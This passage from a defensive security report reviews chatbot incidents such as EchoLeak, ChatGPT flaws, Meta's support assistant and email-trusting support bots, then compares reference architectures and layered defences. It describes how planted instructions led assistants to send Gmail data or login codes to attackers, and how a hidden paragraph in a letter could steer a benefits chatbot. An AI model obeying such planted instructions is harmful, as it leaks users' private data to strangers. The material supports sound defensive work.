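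Wiz (2025), a cloud-security company, lists an exposed secret as one of the ways the attackers got in, so the first control to fail was the safekeeping of credentials. Multi-factor login would not have helped Salesloft's customers much, because a token represents a login that has already happened. A token that worked only from Drift's own servers, or opened only the records the chatbot needed, would have been less useful to a thief. Salesforce and Salesloft eventually revoked the tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app store.

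Flaws in a chatbot's own web page can be just as serious. ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Parameter used such a link to take over the accounts of people who opened it. After a user logs in, the browser stores proof of the login and sends it with each request, so code that runs as part of ChatGPT's page can do whatever the user can do there.

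ChatGPT tries to keep untrusted code out of that page. It can turn code in an answer into a small working web page, called a preview, which it runs in a frame with a different web address. Browsers treat the frame as a separate website, so the preview cannot read the page around it. The preview can still send messages to that page, which is normal because websites often need their parts to communicate.

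The researchers' conversation also contained a graph. To display it, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a mathematics library that listens for messages about its on-screen keyboard. MathLive did not check who sent these messages, so a message from the preview could make it insert the attacker's content into the main page, outside the protective frame.

ChatGPT's content security policy then blocked scripts written directly into the page. But it allowed scripts from YouTube, and a YouTube service would return part of a request as a script. The attacker's code, included in such a request, came back as an approved script and ran with ChatGPT's identity. Microsoft's policy had failed in a similar way in EchoLeak.

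The researchers could list a victim's conversations, read one that the victim had never shared, and send its contents to an outside server. In the final version of the attack, the victim only had to open the link while signed in. OpenAI fixed the problem on 26 October 2026 and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers a bit low for such a serious flaw.

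This attack was possible because MathLive lacked a check on the sender, which is a standard precaution in web programming. Nobody deceived the victim's chatbot, and the victim did not have to ask it anything.

In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported a different ChatGPT flaw, which combined a software failure with prompt injection. ChatGPT runs users' code in containers, sealed-off environments that cannot contact other users' containers directly. However, all the containers could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach text to an item in this service, and a container from any other account could read that text.

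An attacker could leave instructions in a service shared between accounts, then use a prompt or a shared conversation to make the victim's ChatGPT look for them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering the victim's question as usual. Isolation between accounts, a conventional control, had failed, but ChatGPT would not have fetched the email without the planted instructions. Better isolation would therefore have closed this route without making the model harder to deceive. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since shut down the shared service.

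### Staff who use unapproved services

Data can also leave an organisation without any attacker. A caseworker at the benefits agency pastes a six-page doctor's letter into a free chatbot to get a summary. She is allowed to open the letter, so the agency's access checks have worked. But the agency has no contract with the chatbot's operator and cannot control whether the operator stores the letter, trains a model on it or loses it in a breach.

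*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) examined how often people take such risks. In June and July 2024, the study screened 3,270 UK adults chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The final analysis covered 906 of these regular users, including 601 who used chatbots at work.

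Of the 601 respondents, 22% reported sharing sensitive information. When asked about redaction, about 29% said they did not use chatbots with sensitive information, and another 22% said they always redacted it. The remaining 49% redacted it sometimes, rarely or never, including 19% who never did. But more than 92% said they had never entered the most dangerous details, such as passwords, bank account details or passport numbers, at work.

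Of all 906 regular users, 54% did not know that a provider could use their data to improve a model, and only 14% knew they could opt out.

People were describing their own behaviour, so the true rates could be higher. Grosse and Ebert made the survey anonymous to encourage honest answers, but they point out that someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not think of this as sharing sensitive information. The work percentages also combine approved and unapproved use, so they do not show how many people were breaking their employer's rules. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf* (Heaton, 2026) cites a figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that 71% of employees have used AI tools their employer never approved. That figure presumably includes people who used such a tool only for minor tasks, such as improving an email's subject line.

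Zscaler, a security vendor that inspects its customers' internet traffic, analysed 989.3 billion AI-related transactions from January to December 2025. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports that transfers of company data to AI tools rose by 93% over the year, to 18,033 terabytes. Zscaler also recorded more than 410 million violations of data-protection rules involving ChatGPT, up 99%, and over 242 million involving the coding assistant Codium, up 100%.

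The terabytes include all company data sent to AI tools, most of which may be harmless. The violations are more useful to a security manager because they involve material such as financial records, health data and source code. But a violation means only that outgoing data matched a rule. The match may be a false alarm, one document may trigger several rules, and the software may have stopped the upload. ChatGPT and Codium together had about one violation for every 1,500 AI transactions of all kinds.

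Violations roughly doubled while the volume of data nearly doubled, as one would expect if employees used AI more and were about as careless as before. Zscaler sells the inspection it recommends as a remedy, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

These measurements are hard to compare with the survey. Grosse and Ebert counted people, so an employee who pastes in customer records every day counts once but could produce hundreds of violations in Zscaler's data. Zscaler's figures also include tools that many employers provide, such as Microsoft Copilot. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses, and both suggest that sensitive uploads are routine, though neither measures how many harmed anyone.

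A ban on well-known chatbots would miss much of the traffic. The writing assistant Grammarly accounted for 38% of Zscaler's measured transfers, compared with 21% for ChatGPT, and people may not think of using a grammar checker as sending documents anywhere. Heaton argues that staff bypass security policies that don't let them do their jobs, and that a stricter ban won't fix this. An approved assistant that could summarise the long letter would remove the caseworker's reason to go elsewhere. The agency could also use software that checks outgoing data, though a rule that detects account numbers may miss a doctor's description of an illness.

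### Functions that do not check who is asking

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could send password reset links to people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Attackers began using it on other people's accounts around 17 April, according to a filing with Maine's attorney general described in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026).

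Krebs on Security (2026) reports that pro-Iranian hackers released a video of the method on Telegram. The attacker connected through a server near the victim's home town, started a password reset and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the system did not properly verify that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. Meta blames a bug in a separate part of the code and maintains that the support tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". This may be true of the language model, since ordinary software should compare the addresses and the model should not decide who owns an account. But the account recovery service still failed at its main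 task, wherever the bug was, because it gave accounts to people who did not own them.

Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that had it. Meta's letter and the hackers' own description of the attack both indicate that the attackers could not get past this step, although Tangermann wrote at the time that they could.

Meta told Maine that the attack had potentially affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek explains that this is an upper limit, because some of the people who reset passwords through the tool may have been the accounts' rightful owners. The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Intruders could have read direct messages, dates of birth and contact details, though Meta did not know what they had looked at. Meta discovered the attack on 31 May, about six weeks after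 it began, and switched the tool off the same day.

Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and that seems right. The attackers asked for a password reset, which the tool was built to provide, and the request was wrong only because they were not entitled to make it.

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, found similar weaknesses in support chatbots that communicate by email. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) say in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the research earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. Many support chatbots email customers a copy of the conversation. One of them also accepted messages by email and trusted the sender's address, which can be forged. De Ceukelaire posed as a customer and got the chatbot to send that customer a phishing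 message from the company's real support address.

The danger is greater when the chatbot can look up account data. In some cases De Ceukelaire sent a request in a customer's name and received a copy of the confidential reply. Standard email authentication did not always prevent this, because the mail system could verify one address while the chatbot used another to find the account. Another chatbot asked for a one-time code and limited the number of guesses, but it treated a different spelling of the same email address as a new customer and allowed more guesses.

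In these cases, the chatbots had no reliable way to link the person making the request to the account it concerned. A request from a forged sender can be one that the chatbot would be right to carry out for the real customer, so a guardrail that reads only the text cannot detect the forgery. Some of De Ceukelaire's other attacks did rely on prompt injection, including one in which planted instructions made an assistant pass on a login code from the company's support inbox.

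Heaton advises businesses to list every action their chatbot can take and to ask how it verifies the person behind each request. At the benefits agency, emailing a decision letter is the obvious concern. The software should send the letter only for a claimant who has logged in, and only to the address already on her file. Changing that address should require a separate check, or a former partner could change it and then ask for the letter.

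### Threats and failed controls

In EchoLeak and the September ChatGPT flaw, injected instructions started the theft, and gaps in conventional controls let the data out. Most of the other cases required only a gap in conventional controls, without any injected instructions.

| Threat | Asset | Attacker | Failed control | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails, files and chat history in the model's input | Outsider who can email an employee | Injection classifier, link filter and list of permitted sites | Yes, indirect |
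| Slack assistants with too much access | Data and actions open to the service account | Colleague with fewer rights | Check of the asking user's permissions | Not needed |
| McHire | Applicants' contact details and chats | Anyone who guesses the staff password | Strong password; authorisation check in the API | No |
| Salesloft Drift | Salesforce records and keys to other systems | Criminals with stolen tokens | Safekeeping of credentials | No |
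| ChatGPT shared link, October 2026 | Private conversations and control of the account | Anyone who gets a signed-in user to open a link | Check on who sent a message to the page | No |
| ChatGPT shared service, September 2026 | Conversation and connected accounts, such as Gmail | Outsider with a ChatGPT account | Isolation between accounts | Yes |
| Staff uploads to unapproved services | Customer records, health data, source code | None at first; the employee means well | Control over where staff send data | No |
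| Meta's support assistant | Instagram accounts and their messages | Stranger who knows the username | Match between the email address given and the one on file | No, or barely |
| Support chatbots that trust email senders | Customers' account data and the company's email address | Outsider posing as a customer | Verification of the sender | Not needed; some variants use it |

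## What the published reference architectures contain

The failures in these incidents occurred in very different parts of the systems: a link filter, a staff password, an over-privileged service account, and a missing comparison between two email addresses. Reference architectures help designers consider each of these parts before building. Four published designs cover chatbots in some detail, but they vary widely in how much work they leave to the reader.

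The more detailed of the two official designs is in *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024), in which ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, gives companies and government departments 35 numbered recommendations. The Singapore Government's abstract architecture organises a playbook of security controls by component, so that an agency can look up the controls for the component it is working on. The other two designs come from suppliers. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* covers simple chatbots, chatbots with RAG, and agents that carry out tasks. AWS's *Hardening the RAG chatbot architecture powered by Amazon Bedrock* describes a single chatbot built from Amazon's cloud services.

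The AWS design is the only one a team could almost build from directly. It names a service for each job and shows how a question passes from one to the next. The team would still have to write the access policies and filter rules, and it would want to replace the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which is several generations old. The French and Singaporean designs are conceptual diagrams, and ANSSI warns that its own is "not intended to be prescriptive". Cisco's design is somewhere in between. It lists threats and countermeasures for each component but leaves developers to choose the products and connect them.

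### ANSSI's general architecture

ANSSI places the model between an input filter and an output filter. A database holds the documents for retrieval, and plugins (ANSSI's word for tools) connect the model to email and other business software. Users, developers, administrators and auditors have access to the system. These groups change across its three phases, which are training, deployment (when the organisation integrates and tests the model) and production.

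ANSSI treats the chatbot first as an ordinary business application that needs the same basic security as any other. Basic security would have dealt with McHire's "123456" password. ANSSI then adds three classes of AI-specific attack, taken from CNIL, the French data protection authority. In a manipulation attack, someone sends malicious queries to the live system to make it give unexpected answers, take dangerous actions or stop working. In an infection attack, someone tampers with the system during training by altering the data or planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular query can trigger. In an exfiltration attack, someone steals information from the live system, such as its training data, user data or model weights.

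Real attacks don't always fit neatly into one of these classes. EchoLeak was both manipulation and exfiltration. The landlord who hides instructions in a letter to the benefits agency neither queries the assistant nor tampers with its training, so a team working only from the three definitions could overlook his attack. ANSSI covers this kind of attack in its advice on connections to other software, which discusses indirect prompt injection through emails and web pages.

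ANSSI leaves out personal data protection, which it considers outside its expertise, and refers readers to CNIL and others. A benefits agency would need a second guide for many of its concerns.

### ANSSI's recommendations

ANSSI considers access rights separately for training data, documents added in production, and users' questions and answers. It says a model should be trained only on data that its users may see, which is much the same rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed a year later. Documents added in production can keep their access rights if the storage software supports this. If the organisation retrains the model on users' conversations, one person's question can appear in another person's answer, so ANSSI wants the organisation to reconsider access rights at every retraining.

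ANSSI also asks customers of ready-made AI tools to review regularly, for example every month, what those tools can access. A product update can change that access without the customer deciding to change it.

The input filter should block malicious questions and questions outside the service's purpose. The output filter should remove details of the model's internals and anything the organisation has defined as sensitive, and a length limit restricts how much a single answer can leak. ANSSI is fairly cautious about filters, describing them as one layer among several that can catch "some" malicious queries.

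Answers should also consist only of character strings, mainly to avoid revealing the model's prediction scores. This rule could have a second benefit, because EchoLeak's image would not have loaded if Copilot had displayed its answers as plain text.

Two recommendations restrict what the assistant may do by itself. A person must approve critical actions, such as making bank transfers, publishing content or creating privileged user accounts. ANSSI also strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions when the system handles content that the organisation doesn't control, such as emails or web pages. The second is more demanding for a chatbot because it applies to small actions as well as critical ones.

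The organisation needs to document and approve every connection between the chatbot and other software. It should filter and encrypt the traffic, authenticate whoever is connecting, and then check separately that they are allowed to use the resource. The assistants in Slack that Beede tested failed at this last step because they acted with the rights of a service account.

ANSSI recommends separate environments for training, deployment and production, each with its own network, machines, storage, accounts and passwords. Different people work in each one, and a password stolen from a developer shouldn't give access to live case files. In production, the chatbot should also be isolated from other business applications, so that an intruder who takes it over can't easily reach systems such as payroll.

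Of the four, only ANSSI asks for a fallback without AI. Users must still be able to do what they came to do if the chatbot fails or starts giving inconsistent answers. A fallback also makes it easier to switch the chatbot off after an attack, as Meta did with its support assistant, because people can still get help.

The logging advice is that the organisation should record what the user typed separately from what the software sent to the model, and should also log tool calls, retrieved data and the output filter's actions. In the landlord's attack, an investigator would see something wrong only in the record of what the software sent to the model.

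### The Singaporean and commercial designs

The Singapore Government based its diagram on one by the research company Gartner and added ordinary IT components. The diagram separates a development environment, where engineers fine-tune models, from a runtime environment, where people use them. Eight labels mark the parts that have controls specific to language models: engineers' devices, training data, the foundation model, the fine-tuned model, the running model, the document store, the interface application, and retrieval and agents.

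For the ordinary IT parts, the Singapore Government refers its agencies to their existing security policies, called IM8, and other organisations to general standards. This avoids repetition, but many of the worst incidents began in ordinary IT. A developer who read only the playbook's advice on language models could still omit an authorisation check from an API, as happened with McHire.

Cisco begins with the system prompt, which it calls "the first line of defense", but warns that prompts alone cannot prevent every kind of misuse. For chatbots with RAG, it adds access rights for each user and application, read-only database connections, and a scan of documents for injected instructions. It also suggests spotlighting, which is not a deterministic control. Software marks retrieved text, for instance by putting a special character between every word, and the system prompt instructs the model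 not to follow instructions in the marked text.

Cisco considers spotlighting unnecessary if all the documents come from trusted sources. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a document from a trusted source can include an outsider's words, as the caseworker's note included the landlord's.

For agents, Cisco recommends tools with least privilege, credentials stored where the model cannot access them, and human approval for actions that need elevated privileges. It also recommends that actions always come from the model, never directly from user input. This stops a user from sending commands straight to a tool, but it doesn't help when someone has manipulated the model. For sending a decision letter, a button the claimant presses would be safer than a request the model composes.

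Cisco recommends an input or output filter against most of the threats it lists, and it sells AI Defense, a product for protecting AI applications. The advice may still be sound, but Cisco's commercial interest is relevant to deciding how much to spend on filters.

In the AWS design, a question first passes through protection against floods of traffic and a web application firewall, which blocks common attacks. It then goes through a gateway to a small program that fetches the conversation history and assembles the model's input. Traffic between services stays on a private network. AWS organises its advice around eight "anti-patterns", or common mistakes, from missing authentication to inadequate testing.

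That advice includes listing the input the system allows instead of the input it forbids, because attackers can quickly get around a list of forbidden items. This works well for a field that should contain a date, but much less well for a chatbot, since an injected instruction can consist entirely of ordinary words and punctuation.

The AWS design has a larger gap for anyone with confidential records. Its document store contains only public documents, and its final diagram starts with unauthenticated users, although missing authentication is the first mistake AWS lists. AWS calls for strict permissions on databases and storage but doesn't explain how two users of the same chatbot would get different documents. The design would suit a service like GOV.UK Chat better than the benefits agency's assistant.

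### The designs compared by component

The Singapore Government keeps its detailed controls in the playbook under the eight labels, so "no separate component" in its column doesn't mean it has no control for that job.

| Component | ANSSI | Singapore Government | Cisco | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Authenticate users of public services; keep internal staff directories out of internet logins | No separate component | Authentication and access control, with no method specified | Standard login protocols; multi-factor login for privileged accounts; diagram shows unauthenticated users |
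| Input check | Block malicious and off-purpose questions | Secure proxy in front of the application | Block injection and off-topic questions; limit the rate of messages | Allowed characters and lengths; web firewall; guardrails |
| Retrieval | Access rights by role; assess trust in outside sources | Approved internet and internal sources only | Rights per user and per application; scan documents | Public documents only; no rights per user |
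| Model | Separate environments; train only on data its users may see | Distinguishes a model the agency runs from a cloud service | Test before choosing a model and after fine-tuning | Private connection; limits on which models the organisation can use |
| Tools | Human approval for critical actions; limit or ban automatic actions on outside content | Agent component that calls other services | Least privilege; hidden credentials; human approval for privileged actions | None in the design |
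| Output check | Remove sensitive data and model details; limit length | No separate component | Remove harmful content and sensitive data; check facts | Clean answers before display; redact personal data |
| Logs | Question, processed input, retrieved data, tool calls, filtering, answer | No separate component | User inputs, agent steps and resulting actions | Prompts, answers, retrievals and service calls, in storage that prevents changes |

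The designs are most alike in their filters and logs. They differ most on tools, which ANSSI restricts according to where the content came from and Cisco according to how much power the tool has. An assistant that emails a summary to its own user needs very little power, so Cisco's approach might let it act alone, while ANSSI's would restrict it once it had read outside mail. In the Copilot Cowork flaw, emails to the user carried images that leaked data, which suggests that ANSSI's approach is safer in this case.

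None of the three detailed guides specifically requires the output check to remove links and images that point to outside addresses. ANSSI mentions malicious links in answers as a form of attack but leaves them off its list of things to filter. AWS warns against displaying answers without cleaning them, which a careful developer might read as covering images. The guides should have stated this requirement explicitly, given how many thefts have used this route.

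### How deployment changes the safeguards

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) examined which safeguards different kinds of system need. They searched four databases, found 2,217 references and kept 198 that propose attacks or defences, from which they compiled 47 safeguards. They worked through four example systems using STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service, and scored each threat on CVSS, a 0-to-10 scale for the severity of security flaws.

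A threat's score can depend on where the model runs. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 when an application's model runs in the cloud and 5.0 when the chatbot runs on the user's own device, because the attacker then needs the device or malware on it. The conversation can also stay on the device, but the operator loses other protections. It can't limit the number of queries, malware can switch off the logs, and an attacker with a copy of the model can study it for as long as they like. The useful safeguards are then protected hardware and security software on the device, which the operator of a public service can hardly require.

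An organisation that runs the model on its own premises has to install and configure its own firewalls, access controls and rate limits. A cloud provider supplies these, but someone still has to configure them properly, and the defaults may be unsafe. The provider's staff are also possible insider threats. The insider threat has the same CVSS score in both cases, which Moia and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of the scale.

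The risks to a chatbot that handles sensitive data depend largely on what the model can reach. Without outside content or tools, the main danger is what users type, or text they paste without noticing hidden instructions. A model with access to email also takes in text from strangers. In the personal assistant example, an email that makes the assistant run an attacker's code scores 7.1. Moia and colleagues still recommend filters for such a system, but they add minimum permissions, an isolated place to run code, and constant monitoring to limit the damage when an attack gets past the filters.

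Under their definitions, a chatbot may query a database but has no tools. The benefits agency's assistant can send email, so it counts as an agent and needs the longer list of safeguards, even if the agency calls it a chatbot. They also group poisoned document stores with poisoned training data, which fills a gap in ANSSI's three classes.

The scores come from the researchers' judgements of how hard each attack is and how much harm it does, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Moia and colleagues also found no method for measuring how much protection two safeguards provide together. They recommend several layers of safeguards but can't say how many are enough.

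### What NIST and ETSI have published, and whom it binds

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a general catalogue of safeguards. The federal standard FIPS 200 requires US federal agencies to use it for most of their systems, and many other organisations use it by choice. NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system.

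NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned subjects: assistants based on LLMs, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST renamed the project on 20 October, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

There is no overlay for chatbots yet. NIST has posted a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts when a machine will break down. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first draft overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page listed no draft in October, so the work appears to be late.

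In the outline, NIST goes through existing controls and explains how to apply each one to AI, and the chatbot overlay will probably take the same form. For least privilege, for example, an organisation would work out the minimum access that each user, service, model and data pipeline needs. Other candidate controls include preventing exfiltration, filtering output, and accepting input only from trusted sources.

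NIST assumes that the organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system and leaves it to add others as needed. An agency that rates its case files as high impact would need more controls. NIST is also revising the list of attacks behind the overlays. The new draft, released in a bulletin of 9 November (NIST, 2026), concentrates on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

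Europe is further along. In January 2026 the European standards organisation ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It covers risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223* describes the standard's 13 principles, which span five phases from secure design to end of life. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice. It applies to AI systems in general, so an organisation would still need a design for its own chatbot.

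National standards bodies adopt European standards as their own, but following them is voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. Estonia's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists "None" under directives and regulations, so for now the standard mostly matters to suppliers whose customers ask for it.

The four designs aren't binding by themselves either, but some of ANSSI's recommendations refer to binding rules, such as data protection law on how long an organisation may keep users' conversations and the French government's rules on where public bodies may host their systems.

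### The shared design at the benefits agency

The benefits agency could assemble most of a design from these sources. The claimant would log in through a public service separate from the staff directory. A proxy would limit how many questions one account can send, and an input filter would block the obvious attacks. The software would fetch her case file using the identifier from her login, search the policy documents separately, and scan letters for injected instructions before adding them to a file.

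The model would run in its own environment, with only approved connections to other systems. Its database tool could read only one claimant's file and could not change anything. An output filter would check for sensitive details, and the log would record the question, the full input and every tool call. If the assistant failed, claimants could still phone a caseworker.

Email is harder because case files contain letters from outsiders, so ANSSI's advice points towards not letting the assistant send email on its own. Instead, the claimant could press a button, and ordinary software would send the decision letter to the address on her file. Even if the landlord's hidden paragraph got past the scan, the assistant could no longer email her new address to him.

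The landlord could still make the assistant tell her that she owes him money. That answer contains no stolen data and triggers no tool, so only a filter could block it. The filter would have to detect that the claim is false, or at least that it came from the landlord and not the agency.

Her own file might also contain a neighbour's report about who lives with her, or her former partner's current address. The designs would have the agency check whether she may open the file, but she may be entitled to see only part of it. The agency would have to classify its records in finer detail before the assistant could use them, which would be slow and expensive for old case files.

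The designs also do little about someone who already has her password. The former partner could log in as her, pass every authentication and access check, and read whatever she can. If the agency later let the assistant change contact details, it would also need the check that Meta's system lacked. ANSSI and Cisco both call for authorisation checks on sensitive actions, but neither discusses that check in detail.

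Finally, the agency would have to set its own priorities. ANSSI, Cisco and AWS all recommend combining filters, restricted access and monitoring, but none gives figures for how many attacks each measure stops. Their guidance would not help a security manager choose between a better filter and a year of sorting old case files if the budget covered only one.

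## The case for detecting and blocking attacks in layers

Security specialists who would buy the better filter accept that it will miss some attacks. They argue that no single check has to stop everything, because an attacker must get past all of them. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) compares the checks to slices of Swiss cheese, an image borrowed from the psychologist James Reason. An attack gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

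The benefits agency can add filters to its existing chatbot without first sorting years of case files. Filters can also catch harm that access rights don't prevent, such as an answer that repeats the landlord's false claim that the claimant owes him money.

### How the checks work

Input classifiers examine text before the model processes it. The simplest ones compare it with a list of known attack phrases. This is fast and takes little compute, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the attack. Others use embeddings, as document search does, to measure how close a message is to examples of hostile messages, so a reworded attack may still score high. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

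Some safeguards use signals other than the meaning of the text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, assembled a stack of seven safeguards. One blocks text to which the chatbot's own model assigns a very low probability, such as a string of gibberish. Two probes classify a prompt from the numbers the model computes while processing it. Another runs several copies of the prompt with a tenth of the characters changed and takes a vote, on the theory that small changes break an attack more easily than an honest question.

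Many of these methods produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the software blocks a message. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also block more ordinary requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds so that each scoring safeguard blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The safeguards did not block the same share of other collections of harmless text, so the benefits agency would need to set its thresholds using its own claimants' questions.

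Marking untrusted text helps the model distinguish instructions from material to read. One method is spotlighting, which Cisco suggests. Another is to put the untrusted text, such as a landlord's letter, between tags and add a line to the system prompt saying not to follow instructions inside them. This adds little overhead, but the model may still follow instructions in the letter.

Taint tracking instead records the mark in ordinary software. In CivicShield, the software labels all text from users and retrieved documents as tainted, and any answer or tool request that draws on tainted text needs another check before it leaves the system. Everything in the input can influence the answer, so it is hard to know which text the model drew on. The cautious rule is to treat every answer as tainted once the input contains a letter, which at the benefits agency would cover most answers about a case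 file.

Output filters check the answer before the user gets it. They can check for bank account numbers, passages from the system prompt or links to outside addresses, and they work regardless of how the attack got in. But they have to run early enough, and in SearchLeak Microsoft's filter ran too late. They also need information about who will receive the answer, because the claimant's new address looks the same in a message to her as in a message to her former landlord.

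Conversation monitoring looks for patterns across messages. Software can keep a running risk score that rises as a conversation moves towards forbidden subjects, which might have caught the series of reasonable-looking questions in CoSnitch. It can also track the assistant's actions. *Input threats*, guidance from the non-profit security organisation OWASP, recommends recording the order of tool calls, storing that record where the assistant cannot change it, and watching for sensitive operations after the assistant has retrieved outside content. An email to the landlord just after the assistant read his letter would fit that pattern.

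### The BSI's countermeasures

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has warned about these attacks for several years. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), BSI called them an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. Its broader guide to language models, by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024), includes a table matching countermeasures to risks, because one countermeasure can reduce several risks.

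In November 2025 Germany's BSI published a guide to "evasion attacks", a term that covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and other manipulation of a running model. Paganini (2025), in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, quotes the announcement, which addresses developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that operate a ready-trained model. The BSI claims only that the countermeasures can make attacks more difficult or reduce the damage.

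Hussain, in *BSI*, a summary on the blog of the German company ayedo, describes four levels of countermeasures:

- **The model and its input.** Filters check text before and after the model processes it. Developers separate instructions from user data with delimiters or structured prompts, and they can train the model to resist attacks.
- **Data and execution.** The organisation isolates processes from each other and gives the model only the permissions it needs.
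- **Connections to other systems.** The organisation limits the actions the model can trigger. One suggested design uses two models, so that the one with privileges is separate from the one that processes untrusted text. Another breaks a complex task into a plan whose steps can be verified.
- **Management.** Staff label what the model produces, keep the basis for its decisions traceable, and prepare for incidents.

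The BSI also suggests a baseline, in which Hussain names three measures: limiting the model's actions, labelling data and the reasons for actions, and using structured prompts. None of these is a classifier, so an organisation that followed this advice would restrict its assistant before buying a filter. The BSI therefore supports layers of defence, but not necessarily layers of detection.

*Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a summary from the German crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, explains that the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, compiled its countermeasures from public sources and verified that existing tools or software libraries contain them. An agency could therefore install them, but their availability doesn't show how many attacks they stop. The BSI doesn't claim that its list is complete and tells readers to keep up with new research themselves. The Decoder's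 *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI's warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution".

### CivicShield's seven layers

CivicShield, which Patil proposed in March 2026, takes layering much further. It is designed for government chatbots that answer questions about topics such as benefits, taxes and licences, and most of its layers borrow a method from another field. The last column of the table gives examples of the federal controls that Patil assigns to each layer, with their codes from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls.

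| Layer | Receives | Checks | Passes on | Federal controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero-trust foundation | Session and signed system prompt | Which databases, services and levels of information the session may use | A token that fixes those permissions | Access enforcement (AC-3); least privilege (AC-6) |
| 2. Perimeter | The user's message | Length, frequency and known attack patterns, after decoding disguised text | Cleaned text | Malicious code protection (SI-3) |
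| 3. Semantic firewall | Cleaned text and earlier messages | Hostile meaning, forbidden topics and gradual drift | Similarity score and taint label | Information flow (AC-4); boundary protection (SC-7) |
| 4. State machine | Scores from the conversation so far | Whether accumulated risk has crossed a limit | Risk score and alert state | Event logging (AU-2); risk assessment (RA-3) |
| 5. Anomaly detection | Statistics about the conversation | Whether it differs from normal use or matches a known attack sequence | Anomaly signal | System monitoring (SI-4) |
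| 6. Consensus | High-risk questions and draft answers | Whether different models agree and consider the answer safe | The answer, or a referral to a person | External services (SA-9) |
| 7. Human review | Escalated conversations | Whether to approve, intervene or take over | The final answer | Incident handling (IR-4) |

Layer 1 is a restriction, since nothing a user types can extend the token's permissions. At the benefits agency, the token could limit a session to one claimant's file. The system also fails safe. For example, the chatbot refuses to answer if a safety classifier stops working.

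In the version Patil simulated, layer 4 keeps a risk score between 0 and 1. The score rises when a message drifts towards a hostile subject, contains signs of manipulation or escalates an earlier request. The software increases monitoring above 0.5 and raises an alert above 0.7. A separate trust level runs from 0 to 4. It falls by 2 when the software detects manipulation and rises by 0.5 with each harmless message, so a claimant needs four harmless messages to recover from a false alarm.

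Patil argues that this forces attackers either to attack quickly and lose trust or to spend many turns building it up. Patil also proves a limit on how many turns an attack can last, but the proof assumes fixed chances of detection. Patil acknowledges that an attacker who adjusts to the system's responses may get around the limit.

Layer 6 would run on only an estimated 5–10% of questions because it requires several extra model calls. With that limit, the design would roughly double the computing cost of each question, not counting human reviewers. Patil estimates that the first four layers would take three to six months to deploy and the rest another six to twelve.

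The mapping covers 14 families of federal controls and would save an agency some work in preparing for a security assessment. But it shows only which layers are relevant to which controls. An assessor would still have to check whether the agency had built each layer properly and whether it worked. The monitoring in Layer 5 also creates obligations. Its logs of how people interact with the chatbot may fall under the Privacy Act, and they are federal records that people could request under freedom-of-information law.

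### The simulation's results

Patil tested simplified versions of layers 2 to 5 on 716 attack scenarios and 720 harmless ones. Layer 2 used 20 attack patterns. Layer 3 used a small embedding model to compare each message with 15 hostile sentences and 15 about government services. Layer 4 kept the risk score, and layer 5 compared six statistics, such as how sharply the conversation changed direction, with those of normal conversations.

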